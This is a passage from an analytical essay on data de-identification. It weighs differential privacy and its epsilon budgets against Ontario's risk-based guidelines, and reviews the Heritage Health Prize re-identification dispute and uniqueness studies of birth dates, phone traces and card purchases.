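A company can also add the noise on each person's device and never collect the true answers. In a simple version, you toss a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Somebody whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" three times in four, and somebody whose true answer is "no" says "yes" one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If 40 percent of people say "yes", the company can estimate that the true share is about 30 percent. Google's RAPPOR tool used a more elaborate form of this method.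 The total error is larger with this method because everyone adds noise.

### What a given epsilon permits

Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the clinic's file and thinks there is a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that Anna is in it. By Bayes' rule, a published result multiplies those odds by the ratio of the result's probability if she is in the file to its probability if she is not. That ratio is at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the odds become at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 percent.

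If the clinic publishes ten such results, each with fresh noise, the ten factors of e multiply to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the total ε is 10. The odds can then rise to about 222 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent.

That is the worst case. If all ten results are noisy counts like the one above, and Anna is in the file, the attacker's suspicion would typically rise to around 30 percent, because averaging the ten counts cancels much of the noise but not all of it. However, the proof guarantees only the upper limit, which is close to certainty at a total ε of 10.

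Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore needs to know the total ε and what it covers. LinkedIn lets marketers query statistics about the people who engage with their posts. According to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, each answer has an ε of only 0.15, but a single analyst's queries can add up to 34.9 in a month. LinkedIn sensibly gives the same noisy answer whenever an analyst repeats a query on the same day, so that nobody can average the noise away, but the monthly total still guarantees almost no privacy.

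Errors in calculating ε can be just as serious. For a release of household electricity data by the companies Recurve and OhmConnect, the technical paper reported an ε of 0.843. Desfontaines found that the paper had used the wrong formula to account for random sampling, and that the right one gives 4.72. If we ignore the small δ, this correction means that a 1 percent suspicion could rise as high as about 53 percent, rather than about 2.3 percent. The published ε for another LinkedIn product was too low by a factor of three because each job change appeared in three successive reports.

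### The case against differential privacy

In *Fool's Gold* (2014), Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy warned that making differential privacy the standard for data would be "a disastrous mistake". They argued that it usually produces "either very wrong research results or very useless privacy protections". Their examples of wrong results include average incomes in the negative millions and correlations well above 1, the highest possible value.

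The added noise can produce an absurd average income. Suppose a town has 100 residents, and the data holder allows for incomes of up to $10 million. One person could then change the average by up to $100,000. With ε at 0.1, the typical noise is ten times that, or about $1 million. If the true average is $50,000, the published figure will be negative nearly half the time.

A competent analyst would not release that figure. If the analyst counts every income above $200,000 as $200,000 and sets ε to 1, the typical noise falls to $2,000. The cap makes the average too low if the town has very rich residents, and the larger ε weakens the protection, but the result is usable. In the blog post *An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), the engineer Anand Sarwate similarly objected that the critics had treated one way of adding noise as the whole of differential privacy and had ignored newer methods.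 Commenters added that the critics had dismissed the reconstruction attack as needing 2ⁿ queries, although the paper they were discussing contains the faster version.

Klinefelter and Chin (2012), in *Differential Privacy as a Response to the Reidentification Threat*, had already answered the complaint about usefulness with a commercial example. They probed Facebook's advertising tool from outside and inferred that the company was apparently using differential privacy to report audience sizes, and that advertisers still found the figures useful. But audience sizes are large counts, which are the easiest case for differential privacy.

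The critics have a stronger case when data is very uneven or groups are small. In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark (2023) considers statistics about companies, which differential privacy suits less well than statistics about people. If one firm accounts for most of an industry's sales, noise large enough to hide that firm also hides the industry's total. For trial tables of business statistics, the US Census Bureau used a variant that protects small firms more than large ones. Even so, Desfontaines calculates that a business with four employees and a payroll of $100,000 would get an ε of about 35.

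Another objection is that the theorems don't measure how likely an attack is. A commenter on *An exercise in careful misreading* who described doing medical research mocked the idea of guarding 100 million hospital visits against someone who already knows all but one of them. But the guarantee doesn't depend on such an attacker existing. It compares what could happen with and without Anna's record, and holds for every attacker, including one who knows almost nothing.

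The comparison also applies to harm. Suppose Anna would have a 1 percent chance of losing her insurance if she stayed out of the clinic's file. With ε at 1, joining the file can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent. Ad hoc de-identification cannot supply such a bound, but the bound depends on a starting risk that somebody still has to estimate. Narayanan and colleagues go too far when they write that provable methods have "precisely calculable risks", because a data holder can calculate the largest possible increase in risk but not how much harm will occur.

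The holder also has to choose ε, and mathematics does not determine that choice. In *Differential Privacy* (2014), Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues wrote that there was still no rigorous method for choosing it, and proposed an economic one. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) rejects the idea that this is the main obstacle. Holders who use other methods face the same difficulty, since k-anonymity requires them to choose k and risk estimation requires them to decide how much risk is acceptable. But ε measures the same thing in every dataset, so outsiders can compare different holders' choices.

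Some research needs individual records. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz argues that researchers catch one another's mistakes by reanalysing the original data in ways that nobody planned. A British study, for example, found that women who ate breakfast cereal were more likely to have boys, but other researchers discredited the result once they could examine the data. Yakowitz also cites Isaac Ehrlich's 1975 finding that each execution saved up to eight lives, which later economists showed to be fragile. That example is less relevant because Ehrlich used national totals rather than individual records.

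Differentially private procedures can generate artificial records that resemble the real ones. Israel's Ministry of Health has published such records for births in 2014, and Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration have done the same for victims of human trafficking. But artificial records reproduce only the patterns their designers chose to preserve, so researchers still have to check surprising results against the originals. Both releases also needed a large ε, 9.98 for the births and 12 for the trafficking victims. At either value, an observer's suspicion about a person could rise from 1 percent to above 99 percent.

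Someone who needs to re-examine a study like the one on breakfast cereal would be better off with access to the real records under contract, which Narayanan and colleagues recommend for most scientific data. The two sides are closer on this point than the title *Fool's Gold* suggests, since Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy accept differential privacy for some tasks and call for a mix of methods.

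### Have provable methods spread since 2015?

In 2015 Narayanan and colleagues hoped that provable methods would spread, but could name only two systems that used them. By December 2025 a public registry listed more than 30 (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*). Apple uses differential privacy to learn which emojis are popular, Google to train the word predictions in its phone keyboard, and the Wikimedia Foundation to publish how often people in each country read each Wikipedia page. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, which led to a dispute about accuracy.

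Much of this growth is in large technology companies that analyse their own users' behaviour. Many of these companies would never have published the underlying records, so their use of differential privacy is little evidence that it is replacing ad hoc de-identification. Khavkin and Toch found that health care has been slower to adopt differential privacy, partly because the data are sensitive and subject to legal requirements.

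They reviewed 42 deployments and 81 academic papers and compared the values of ε. The ceilings in this table follow from their medians and ignore δ:

| Setting | Median ε | Ceiling on a 1 percent suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.1 | 1.1 percent |
| Companies | 2.7 | 13 percent |
| Governments and non-profits | 5.8 | 77 percent |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Many companies count ε per user per day, so their totals keep growing, while a government may publish a dataset only once. Still, the academic studies that made differential privacy look strong used a much smaller ε than the organisations that later adopted it. Khavkin and Toch also found that ε has been rising among both companies and governments.

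They also found that a quarter of the commercial deployments and 59 percent of the academic papers gave no justification for their choice of ε. Some organisations first decided how accurate the results had to be, then chose ε to match. Google, for instance, wanted city travel statistics with an average error of about 3 percent. Working this way resembles the "utility-first" approach that *The Limits of Differential Privacy* says national statistical offices have used since the 1970s. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that the label "differential privacy" may suggest a guarantee that a large ε does not provide.

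Desfontaines defends large values of ε in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, using an invented hospital dataset. A first calculation gives an ε of 42 per patient, and better accounting halves it to 21. Each visit has an ε of 7 and each diagnosis an ε of 2, and three-quarters of patients made only one visit. Desfontaines adds that known attacks do surprisingly badly even when ε is large, though researchers don't fully understand why, and that the usual alternative is an ad hoc method with no limit on privacy loss, which amounts to an infinite ε.

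The last point is a good reason to prefer a large ε to k-anonymity. But a custodian who trusts a release with an ε of 21 because attacks on it have failed is, like a risk-based custodian, relying on tests against today's attackers. Desfontaines notes that if a better attack appears, the custodian can lower ε, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 may not help. However, lowering ε does not protect people whose data is already public.

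Official guidance has started to address these problems. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST calls differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it hard to use well. For example, a buyer may struggle to judge a vendor's claim that its software makes re-identification impossible. The guidance arranges its checks in a pyramid. In the version NIST published with the 2023 draft, the smallest block, at the top, is ε, and the largest block, at the bottom, is the exposure of data during collection. The noise in a company's published statistics does not protect people if thieves steal the original records the company keeps.

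NIST has also proposed to host the public registry, so that organisations can see what others have done. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), 16 practitioners tried an early version with 21 entries and were enthusiastic. Altman and colleagues hope organisations will adopt stronger protection once they can compare deployments, but they also report that informal lists of past deployments are already becoming benchmarks. Israel's Ministry of Health looked at earlier releases and aimed for an ε below 10. If other organisations do the same, today's large values of ε could become the standard without anyone having shown that they are safe.

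## How the risk-based method estimates re-identification

When a custodian shares individual records without differential privacy, no theorem limits what attackers can learn from them. Under the risk-based approach, the custodian instead estimates the risk of re-identification. El Emam has developed ways of doing this for health data and was a main author of the guidelines that Ontario's privacy regulator revised in October 2025. The revised guidelines describe the current form of the method.

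### From a group of records to a percentage

The guidelines define the risk of re-identification as a product:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds.

BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025), a summary by a Canadian law firm, describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The custodian decides whether to publish the data or give it to chosen recipients under contract.
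2. It picks out the quasi-identifiers. Answers to a survey about harassment at work can usually stay as they are, because outsiders don't know them.
3. It sets a threshold. The risk must be below 5 percent if re-identification would seriously invade people's privacy, and may be as high as 9 percent if it would not.
4. It considers three threats: a recipient who deliberately tries to identify people, a recipient who happens to recognise someone, and a data breach. The most probable of these supplies the probability of an attack.
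5. It groups the records that share all their quasi-identifiers. An attacker who has narrowed a person down to one group must guess, so the chance of success is 1 divided by the size of the group.
6. It multiplies the two probabilities and compares the result with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the custodian makes the data less precise or tightens the contracts and security, then calculates again.

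Suppose a hospital publishes a file in which the quasi-identifiers are sex, decade of birth and postcode area, and Maria's record shares all three with ten others. For public releases the guidelines set the probability of an attack at 1, so Maria's risk is 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is just acceptable if the data is fairly harmless. The 5 percent threshold would require groups of 20.

The hospital could use smaller groups if it gave the file to a university under contract. In *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l’anonymisation des renseignements personnels*, a critique of the guidelines, Palisson (2026) reports that they set the probability of a deliberate attack at 0.3 when security and the attacker's skill and motivation are all moderate. If that is the most probable threat, groups of six are enough to bring the re-identification risk down to 5 percent, because 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05.

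For a common illness, accidental recognition may be more likely. The guidelines estimate its probability using Dunbar's number, the idea that a person keeps up with about 150 others. If one person in a hundred had the illness, the chance that a recipient knows at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. The hospital would then need groups of 16.

All these figures depend on step 2. Suppose the file also gives the month of admission, which the hospital did not count as a quasi-identifier. The eleven records might divide like this:

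| Month of admission | Records | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 33 percent |
| March | 3 | 33 percent |
| June | 2 | 50 percent |
| August | 2 | 50 percent |
| October | 1 | 100 percent |

Maria went into hospital in October. A neighbour who saw the ambulance can pick out her record with certainty. If attackers know the month of admission for all eleven patients, their average chance of identifying a patient's record rises from 9 to 45 percent. This average equals the number of different admission months divided by the number of records.

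A threshold of 9 percent also allows many correct guesses in a large file. If a file held 110,000 patients in groups of 11, an attacker who knew everyone's quasi-identifiers and guessed within each group would identify about 10,000 patients correctly on average. The attacker would also get about 100,000 wrong and could not tell which guesses were correct, so the results would be nearly useless to someone compiling profiles for sale. An ex-husband looking for his former wife's record has a better chance of picking it out, because he may recognise something else in it.

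The formula measures only the risk that an attacker picks the right record. Like k-anonymity, it misses the case where everyone in a group has the same diagnosis, so an attacker can learn a person's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. According to Palisson, the guidelines mention this kind of attribute inference but concentrate on the identification of records, because methods for measuring the other risks are less developed.

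### The Heritage Health Prize

In April 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health organisation, offered $3 million for the best prediction of how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. Contestants anywhere in the world could download past insurance claims. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) explain how they prepared three years of data on 113,000 patients, with nearly 2.7 million claims.

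They removed patients with HIV, patients who had had abortions and patients with rare, visible diseases, because Heritage would accept no risk of re-identification for them. For everyone else, they gave ages in ten-year ranges, replaced dates with four-week blocks counted from the patient's first claim of the year, and sorted diagnoses into 45 broad groups. They also deleted some claims of the 9,556 patients with the most claims.

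Heritage set the threshold at 5 percent. The American Medicare agency had already accepted 10 percent for some public files, and researchers preparing Canadian hospital data had used 5 percent. The team allowed 0.8 percent of patients to exceed the threshold, arguing that this was no worse than HIPAA's standard rule, under which about 0.04 percent of people remain unique. That comparison assumes that each of the 0.8 percent has a 5 percent risk, which would give the same expected number of re-identifications as if 0.04 percent of patients were certain to be re-identified. But the exception covers only patients whose risk is above 5 percent. When the team assumed that all of them would be re-identified, the risk limit for the whole file came to 5.8 percent.

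An independent programmer then simulated an attack 10,000 times:

1. The program picked a Heritage patient at random. If that patient was not in the released sample, the attempt failed.
2. Otherwise the simulated attacker received the patient's sex, age group and days in hospital, along with up to five values for each of several details in the claims, such as diagnoses and lengths of stay.
3. The program found every released record that fitted and chose one at random.

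It chose the right record in 0.84 percent of the attempts, which is the 0.0084 that Cavoukian and Castro later quoted.

The simulated attacker did not know which details came from the same claim, or in what order the claims had occurred. Narayanan and Felten attacked the second assumption. They could see no reason why an attacker would not know that a heart attack came before a broken arm. El Emam's team had in fact tested both assumptions, and had also let the attacker know more values:

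| What the attacker knows | Up to 5 values of each detail | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.84 percent | 0.94 percent | 1.17 percent |
| Also the order of one pair of values | 0.96 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Also which details belong to one claim | 3.67 percent | 3.72 percent | 3.87 percent |

Knowing the order of a single pair made little difference to the estimate, though the team did not test an attacker who knew the whole timeline. Knowing the details of one claim in combination more than quadrupled the estimate. Such knowledge is quite ordinary, since colleagues often know that somebody spent three days in hospital with a broken leg.

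Another assumption, that the attacker could not tell whether a patient was in the sample, matters at least as much. It meant that every patient outside the sample counted as a failure and lowered the average. If the sample were a fifth of all patients, as in an example in the article, an average of 0.84 percent for Heritage patients in general would mean about 4.2 percent for those in the file. An attacker who knew that someone was in the file might also have to choose among only four records, rather than among the 20 people those records represent in the wider population. The assumption was reasonable for Heritage, whose patients were unlikely to know whether the sample included them, but it would not be for a file of everyone a hospital had treated.

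### Where the 12.5 percent came from

The contest's organisers asked Narayanan to look for weaknesses in the data. His team had won an earlier contest by identifying the Flickr users in its data and looking up the answers. In *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset*, Narayanan (2011) imagined an attacker who knew a patient's sex and age group, the year of each visit, some of the diagnosis codes and roughly how many there were.

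1. For each number of known codes, Narayanan calculated how large a sample could be with half the patients in it still unique.
2. The results lay almost on a straight line, which he extended to a population of 10 million. This was equivalent to an attacker having some idea of where Heritage's patients lived.
3. At that size, an attacker who knew seven codes could single out about half of the patients who had at least seven.
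4. About a quarter of the patients had that many, and half of a quarter is 12.5 percent.

The two sides later described this calculation differently. Narayanan and Felten wrote that it assumed an adversary would know the year of each visit but not the month or day. They did not mention the seven codes, and neither did the precautionary paper. El Emam and Arbuckle stressed the codes, and objected that most patients don't know many of the codes in their own records. Narayanan's report confirms that the calculation made both assumptions, about the dates and about the codes.

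El Emam and Arbuckle exaggerated the difficulty somewhat. They said the attacker would need formal medical codes, but the file their article describes had only the 45 broad groups, and someone who knew about an illness could often guess its group. Even so, few people know seven of an acquaintance's conditions and the right year for each visit, so Narayanan and Felten were wrong to call this a "slightly different set of assumptions".

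The two percentages also measure different things, so the 15-fold difference between them is not a disagreement about the same risk. El Emam's is the success rate of an attacker who picks any Heritage patient, including patients outside the file. Narayanan's is the share of people in the file who would be unique to an unusually well-informed attacker.

Narayanan's report is milder than his later articles. He thought that large-scale re-identification was probably infeasible because too few people wrote about their medical care online. For example, a San Francisco hospital with around 50,000 trauma patients a year had 117 Yelp reviews. A random Californian also had a less than 0.5% chance of being in the file, so a curious friend had little reason to search it. Narayanan wrote that re-identification posed no privacy risk to patients whose conditions the attacker already knew. That goes too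 far, because an attacker who knows some of a patient's conditions may still learn of others.

El Emam and Arbuckle emphasise that Narayanan did not re-identify anyone. This is true, but he had also written that he lacked the time for a more complete attack. They add that the sponsor decided to release the data because his attack had failed. But Narayanan wrote in his report that he received the data too late to influence its release, and he dated the report 27 May, more than seven weeks after the contest opened.

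His findings may have influenced a later version of the data, though. Narayanan had noticed that doctors who shared patients formed clusters, most of which were probably hospitals. Most clusters had only a few hundred patients, so an attacker who knew which hospital someone used would need far fewer medical details to identify them. El Emam's team cite this analysis to explain why they deleted the code numbers of doctors with unusual patterns of treatment. Narayanan had examined a version with about 145,000 patients, whereas theirs had 113,000.

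### The match with California's hospital data

Narayanan considered California's State Inpatient Database the most important outside source. Approved researchers could buy it for $35. It contained no names, but it gave each patient's month and year of birth, race, hospital and detailed diagnoses. Both datasets also showed the time between a patient's visits. Narayanan claimed that an attacker could match most patients "in a straightforward manner", but did not try it.

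El Emam and Arbuckle replied, "We did that!" and added that the match rate was very small. Their 2012 article describes a less direct test. The team bought the database and used a formula to calculate the share of the contest's patients that an attacker could expect to match correctly. That share was between 0.15 and 1.7 percent for single years, and at most 1.6 percent for all three years together.

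This does not refute Narayanan's claim. The calculation used sex, age, length of stay, number of visits, type of illness and type of procedure, but left out the time between visits, which was central to his argument. The percentages also include patients who never stayed in hospital and so could not appear in the state database. However, a successful match would have produced another record without a name, so the attacker would still have needed a source that linked hospital stays to named people.

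Narayanan and Felten concluded that if the data had to be public, El Emam's team "did the best job of de-identification that one could", but they objected to the team's estimate of the re-identification risk.

### A test on 15,000 patients, and what "works" means

*Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (Cavoukian and El Emam, 2011) describes a more direct test, reported by Deborah Lafky and Peter Kwok. The federal office responsible for health information technology gave a team of statisticians about 15,000 patient records that had been de-identified under HIPAA. The team searched commercial databases of named people for matches, then checked whether the matches were correct. They had correctly identified two patients, or 0.013 percent of the records.

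This is good evidence about an attacker who is a stranger to the patients, starts with nameless records and buys a marketing database. The check against the patients' real identities makes it better than most studies, as Cavoukian and El Emam point out. With only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.002 and 0.05 percent, but even the higher figure is small. The test provides little evidence about relatives and colleagues, who know things that marketing databases don't contain.

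An average can also hide people who are much easier to find. In another study, El Emam identified fewer than 0.5 percent of the patients in a large medical database with any certainty. Most were adolescents, whom he traced through social networks and school websites. Some of the patients took him hours to identify.

Whether such results show that de-identification "works" depends on what "works" means. In a June 2014 passage reposted on a website about data breaches (Dissent, 2014, *Does de-identification work or not*), Barth-Jones asked whether de-identification has to provide an absolute guarantee, or whether a dramatic reduction in risk is enough, as it is for door locks and seat belts. Cavoukian and El Emam had already used the lock comparison in 2011, arguing that nobody would tell people to leave their doors open because a skilled burglar can pick a lock.

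Barth-Jones is right that a method can work without being perfect, and on the evidence of the 15,000 records, removing identifiers under HIPAA defeats nearly all attempts of the kind the team made. But the comparison with seat belts suggests the wrong alternative. A seat belt makes a journey safer for someone who was going to travel anyway, whereas hardly anyone proposes to publish medical records with names. Cavoukian and El Emam similarly compare de-identified data with named data when they calculate that HIPAA's rule reduces the risk at least 2,500-fold. The custodian usually has to choose between publishing the de-identified file and giving it to fewer people, and the 2,500-fold reduction is not relevant to that choice.

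Engineers can also use a long record of crashes to measure how many lives seat belts save. A person can re-identify a neighbour's record without leaving any trace, unlike a burglar who breaks a door. Patients do not usually choose how a hospital protects their records, whereas householders choose and pay for their own locks.

### Unknowable, or only uncertain?

The probability of re-identification always depends on assumptions about what attackers know, which is why Narayanan and Felten call calculating it "a fundamentally meaningless exercise". But even without knowing the true probability, a custodian can learn from the calculation by changing the assumptions and seeing how much the result changes, as engineers do with rainfall in flood forecasts. El Emam's team did this with the Heritage data and found that it hardly mattered whether attackers knew the order of two events, but mattered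 a great deal whether they knew the details of one claim together.

Comparisons of risk between versions of a file are more reliable than the estimated percentages. Whatever else attackers know, they can do at least as well with exact ages as with ages rounded to the decade, because they could do the rounding themselves. Publishing rounded ages instead of exact ones therefore cannot make re-identification easier, now or in twenty years.

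The method cannot give a useful upper limit on re-identification risk for detailed data. With a small table, the custodian can assume that attackers know every column. If each record still matches ten others on every column, nothing else in the table can tell them apart. If the custodian did the same with years of medical claims, nearly everyone with a long history would be unique and the limit would be 100 percent. To get a lower figure, somebody has to decide what attackers will not know. El Emam's team assumed attackers would know at most five values of each detail, then tested 10 and 15. These numbers are plausible, but they don't come from any study of what neighbours or employers know about people's health.

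Barth-Jones's slide presentation *How Anonymous Is Anonymity* criticises researchers for making worst-case assumptions without justifying them. He wants them to specify every step of an attack, including the attacker's motives, and to find the point at which de-identification begins to succeed. These demands are sensible and apply equally to favourable assumptions.

The Heritage estimate is not even the weak lower bound that Narayanan and colleagues take such figures to be, because its assumptions err in both directions:

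| Assumption behind the 0.84 percent | If it is wrong, the true risk is |
|---|---|
| Somebody attempts an attack | Lower |
| The attacker makes no mistakes about the patient | Lower |
| The attacker knows that the patient belongs to Heritage | Lower |
| The attacker cannot tell whether the patient is in the sample | Higher |
| The attacker does not know which details belong to the same claim | Higher |
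| The attacker does not know the order of the claims | Higher |

Nobody has measured how often people try to re-identify data, so it is unknown whether the errors cancel out. The 0.84 percent figure estimates only how often one hypothetical attacker would succeed.

Whether the risk is unknowable also depends on how the custodian releases the data. Suppose a university holds a file on its own server under a two-year contract. The custodian knows who can see the file, can estimate what they know, and can revise the estimate or withdraw the file if circumstances change. The risk is uncertain, but the custodian can estimate it. Once detailed records are public, an estimate would have to cover everyone who might download them and every dataset that might appear later. Narayanan and Felten are right that nobody has a sound basis for a single percentage in that case. But in 2011 Narayanan himself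 judged that large-scale re-identification was unlikely because attackers had too little to work with. That judgement was also a risk estimate based on assumptions, and it was useful even without a percentage.

### How Ontario's guidelines treat the uncertainty

For public data, the Ontario guidelines deal with part of this problem by having custodians assume that an attack is certain to happen at some point, instead of estimating its probability. Palisson objects that this gives the vaccination records of 1950s Provençal olive pickers the same probability of attack as a list of heads of state with terminal cancer. He considers systematically assuming the worst case an exercise in compliance, not an assessment of risk.

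The assumption is false for the olive pickers, but it does little harm, and it means the custodian does not have to invent a probability that nobody can check. It is also a precautionary rule, and it appears in guidelines that El Emam helped to write. The custodian must still make the harder judgement about which columns attackers could know.

Palisson has a stronger case against the figures for private releases. Where security is weak, the guidelines put the chance of attack at 40 percent even if the insider has little skill or motivation. He calls this absurd, and notes that the figures confuse whether somebody will attack, which depends mainly on motive and on what the data contains, with whether the attack will succeed, which depends on skill and security. If 40 percent is much too high, patients get more protection than the method requires, but researchers get vaguer data and the calculation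 looks more exact than it is.

The thresholds have a similar weakness, because they follow precedents set by earlier releases, much as some organisations now choose epsilon based on what others have used. They are also close together. If 9 percent is acceptable for the least harmful data and 5 percent for the most harmful, the method implies that the worst disclosure is less than twice as bad as the mildest. Heritage evidently considered disclosures about HIV or abortion worse than that, since it removed those patients entirely.

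According to BLG, the guidelines say custodians should reassess the risk every two or three years and audit whether recipients are keeping to their agreements. If someone re-identifies people in the data, the custodian should notify those people and retrieve the data where appropriate. Retrieval is realistic for a file held under contract, but the guidelines acknowledge that it may be impossible for public data.

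In a slide presentation, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario asks custodians, "Why should we accept your assessment?" The suggested answers include that the custodian followed a regulator's guidance or a peer-reviewed process. The Commissioner therefore puts the burden of justification on the custodian, as Narayanan, Huey and Felten wanted, but accepts a recognised procedure as evidence, whereas they would ask for a proof or a narrower release.

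The guidelines are also limited by their assumption, quoted by Palisson, that a dataset has "only one row per individual". The Heritage data don't fit this assumption, because half the patients had 11 or more claims, each with its own row. Such a file needs a more complex model, with further assumptions about which claims an attacker knows and whether the attacker can connect them.

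## Studies of how distinctive people's records are

A uniqueness study counts the people whose combination of details nobody else shares. Researchers can do this without naming anyone, so they don't have to guess how many attackers there are or how hard they will try. Researchers must choose which details to compare, and whether to look for matches only in the dataset or in the whole population.

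### Unique in the file, unique in the population, or identifiable

*Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* calls a person "sample unique" if nobody else in the dataset has the same quasi-identifiers, and "population unique" if nobody else in the population does. Anyone in the dataset who is population unique is also sample unique, but someone who is sample unique is often not population unique. For example, a clinic's file might contain only one 41-year-old male dentist from Leeds, although the city has a dozen.

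As in the Weld case, it matters whether the attacker already knows who is in the file. A colleague who knows that the dentist went to that clinic can pick out his record, but a stranger cannot tell which of the twelve it describes.

To identify someone from a distinctive record, an attacker also has to know the details and connect them to a name. Anybody can look up the mayor of Ottawa, so a record that gives that city and occupation identifies its subject. The dates of four supermarket visits may be just as distinctive, but an attacker can't name the shopper without finding out who made those visits.

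### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney 2000) is the source of the most famous figure. It estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code were likely to single out 87 percent of Americans. The figure was 53 percent with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18 percent with the county.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle 2006) used the same three details and found that only 63.3 percent of the population was unique in 2000 and 61 percent in 1990. Golle could not explain why Sweeney's figure was higher, but her way of counting probably accounts for much of the gap. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands. She counted everyone in a band as likely to be unique if the band held no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and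 sex (6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 for ages 19 to 24), and no one if it held more.

The ZIP code of the State University of New York at Stony Brook had 4,666 people in this band, so under the rule none counted as unique. With 300 fewer people, all would have. In either case, a little over a third would be unique if their birth dates fell at random. The rule can therefore overcount or undercount unique people, but most Americans lived in places where it counted everyone as unique.

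The lower figure of 63 percent hardly weakens the case for restricting these details, because it is still more than half the population. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* reports that American officials justified the HIPAA limits with studies suggesting that the three details could single out more than half the population.

Golle's method also shows why less precise birth dates make people much harder to single out. The census gives the number of people of each age and sex in a ZIP code but not their birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. In a group of n people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year, the chance that a given person shares a birthday with no one else is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. If the file gives only the month and year of birth, the chance that no one else matches falls to about (11/12)ⁿ⁻¹. Golle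 found that the typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200, and nine in ten to a group of at least 40.

| Share who are unique | Full birth date | Month and year | Year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a group of 40 | 90 percent | 3 percent | 0 |
| In a group of 200 | 58 percent | Almost 0 | 0 |
| In the United States, 2000 (Golle) | 63.3 percent | 4.2 percent | 0.2 percent |

Cavoukian and Castro cited the last row as evidence that careful de-identification works. Narayanan and colleagues replied that a real file would contain other columns an attacker could use. They misreport Golle's variables as "year, five-digit ZIP code, and birthdate", which leaves out sex, but they are right that the 0.2 percent figure applies only to a file limited to the three details in that row.

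The percentages also leave out people who are nearly unique. Golle found that 14.8 percent of Americans were unique by full birth date, sex and county, but 43.6 percent were in groups of five or fewer.

### Phone records and card purchases

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured uniqueness in the phone records of 1.5 million people. Each record gave the time of a call or text and the antenna that handled it. The researchers picked a few of these time-and-antenna points at random from one person's records, then checked whether anyone else's records contained the same points. Two points singled out more than half of the people, and four singled out 95 percent. De Montjoye calls the share of people singled out "unicity".

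De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) found similar results for card purchases in *Unique in the shopping mall*. They studied three months of transactions by 1.1 million people, and the shop and date of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them.

These tests favour the attacker in one respect, because they take the known points from the dataset itself, and these always match. Someone who saw a neighbour in a café at three o'clock could match that sighting to a file of calls and texts only if the neighbour used the phone there at the time.

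Cavoukian and Castro played down the phone study because it had re-identified nobody and because four points are hard to obtain. Narayanan and Felten answered that many people reveal such points on social networks, and that two known points are likely to be home and work, which acquaintances know and data brokers sell. However, the study's finding that two points single out more than half of users is for random points. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a separate study in which the two antennas each person used most, probably near home and work, singled out up to 35 percent of users. Although this share is smaller, an attacker would need to know only roughly where a person lives and works, which most colleagues know.

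Cavoukian and Castro conceded that there was "no known standard for de-identifying mobility data". The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily an attacker could learn where somebody had been.

### Why coarser data hides birthdays better than journeys

Replacing birth dates with birth years makes people harder to identify because an attacker who knows someone's exact birthday can match only the year, and has no other detail to use instead. But a phone's location trace may contain hundreds of points, so an attacker can make up for less precise points by learning a few more.

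Making data coarser can still leave you unique to someone who knows several points in your trace. Suppose that one person in 1,000 shares any given point, and that the points are independent. In a file of a million people, about 1,000 others share a given point with you and about one shares two. The chance that anyone shares four is about one in a million. If the data are made coarser, so that one person in 100 shares each point, about 100 people match you on two points, which makes you harder to single out. But the chance that anyone matches you on four is still only about 1 percent.

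Real traces are less distinctive than this because real journeys are not independent. Neighbours, for example, often work in the same district. But measurements show the same pattern. In the 2013 study, uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the data's resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduced uniqueness by only about a fifth. A custodian could blur the data much further, but planners would then lose the detail they wanted.

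### The letters in *Science*

In April 2015, Barth-Jones, El Emam, Bambauer, Cavoukian and the biomedical data scientist Bradley Malin published a letter about the card study in *Science*. De Montjoye and Pentland (2015) replied alongside it in *Assessing data intrusion threats*. El Emam also made his objections in a blog post in February 2015, and Barth-Jones made his in a slide presentation.

El Emam (2015), in *Is it safe to anonymize data?*, argued that the 1.1 million people were only a sample, since they were customers of one bank. If the country had 5.5 million adults with cards, each would have a one in five chance of being in the data, and a customer of another bank might have made the same four purchases. Barth-Jones likewise called 1.1 million a "small sample fraction".

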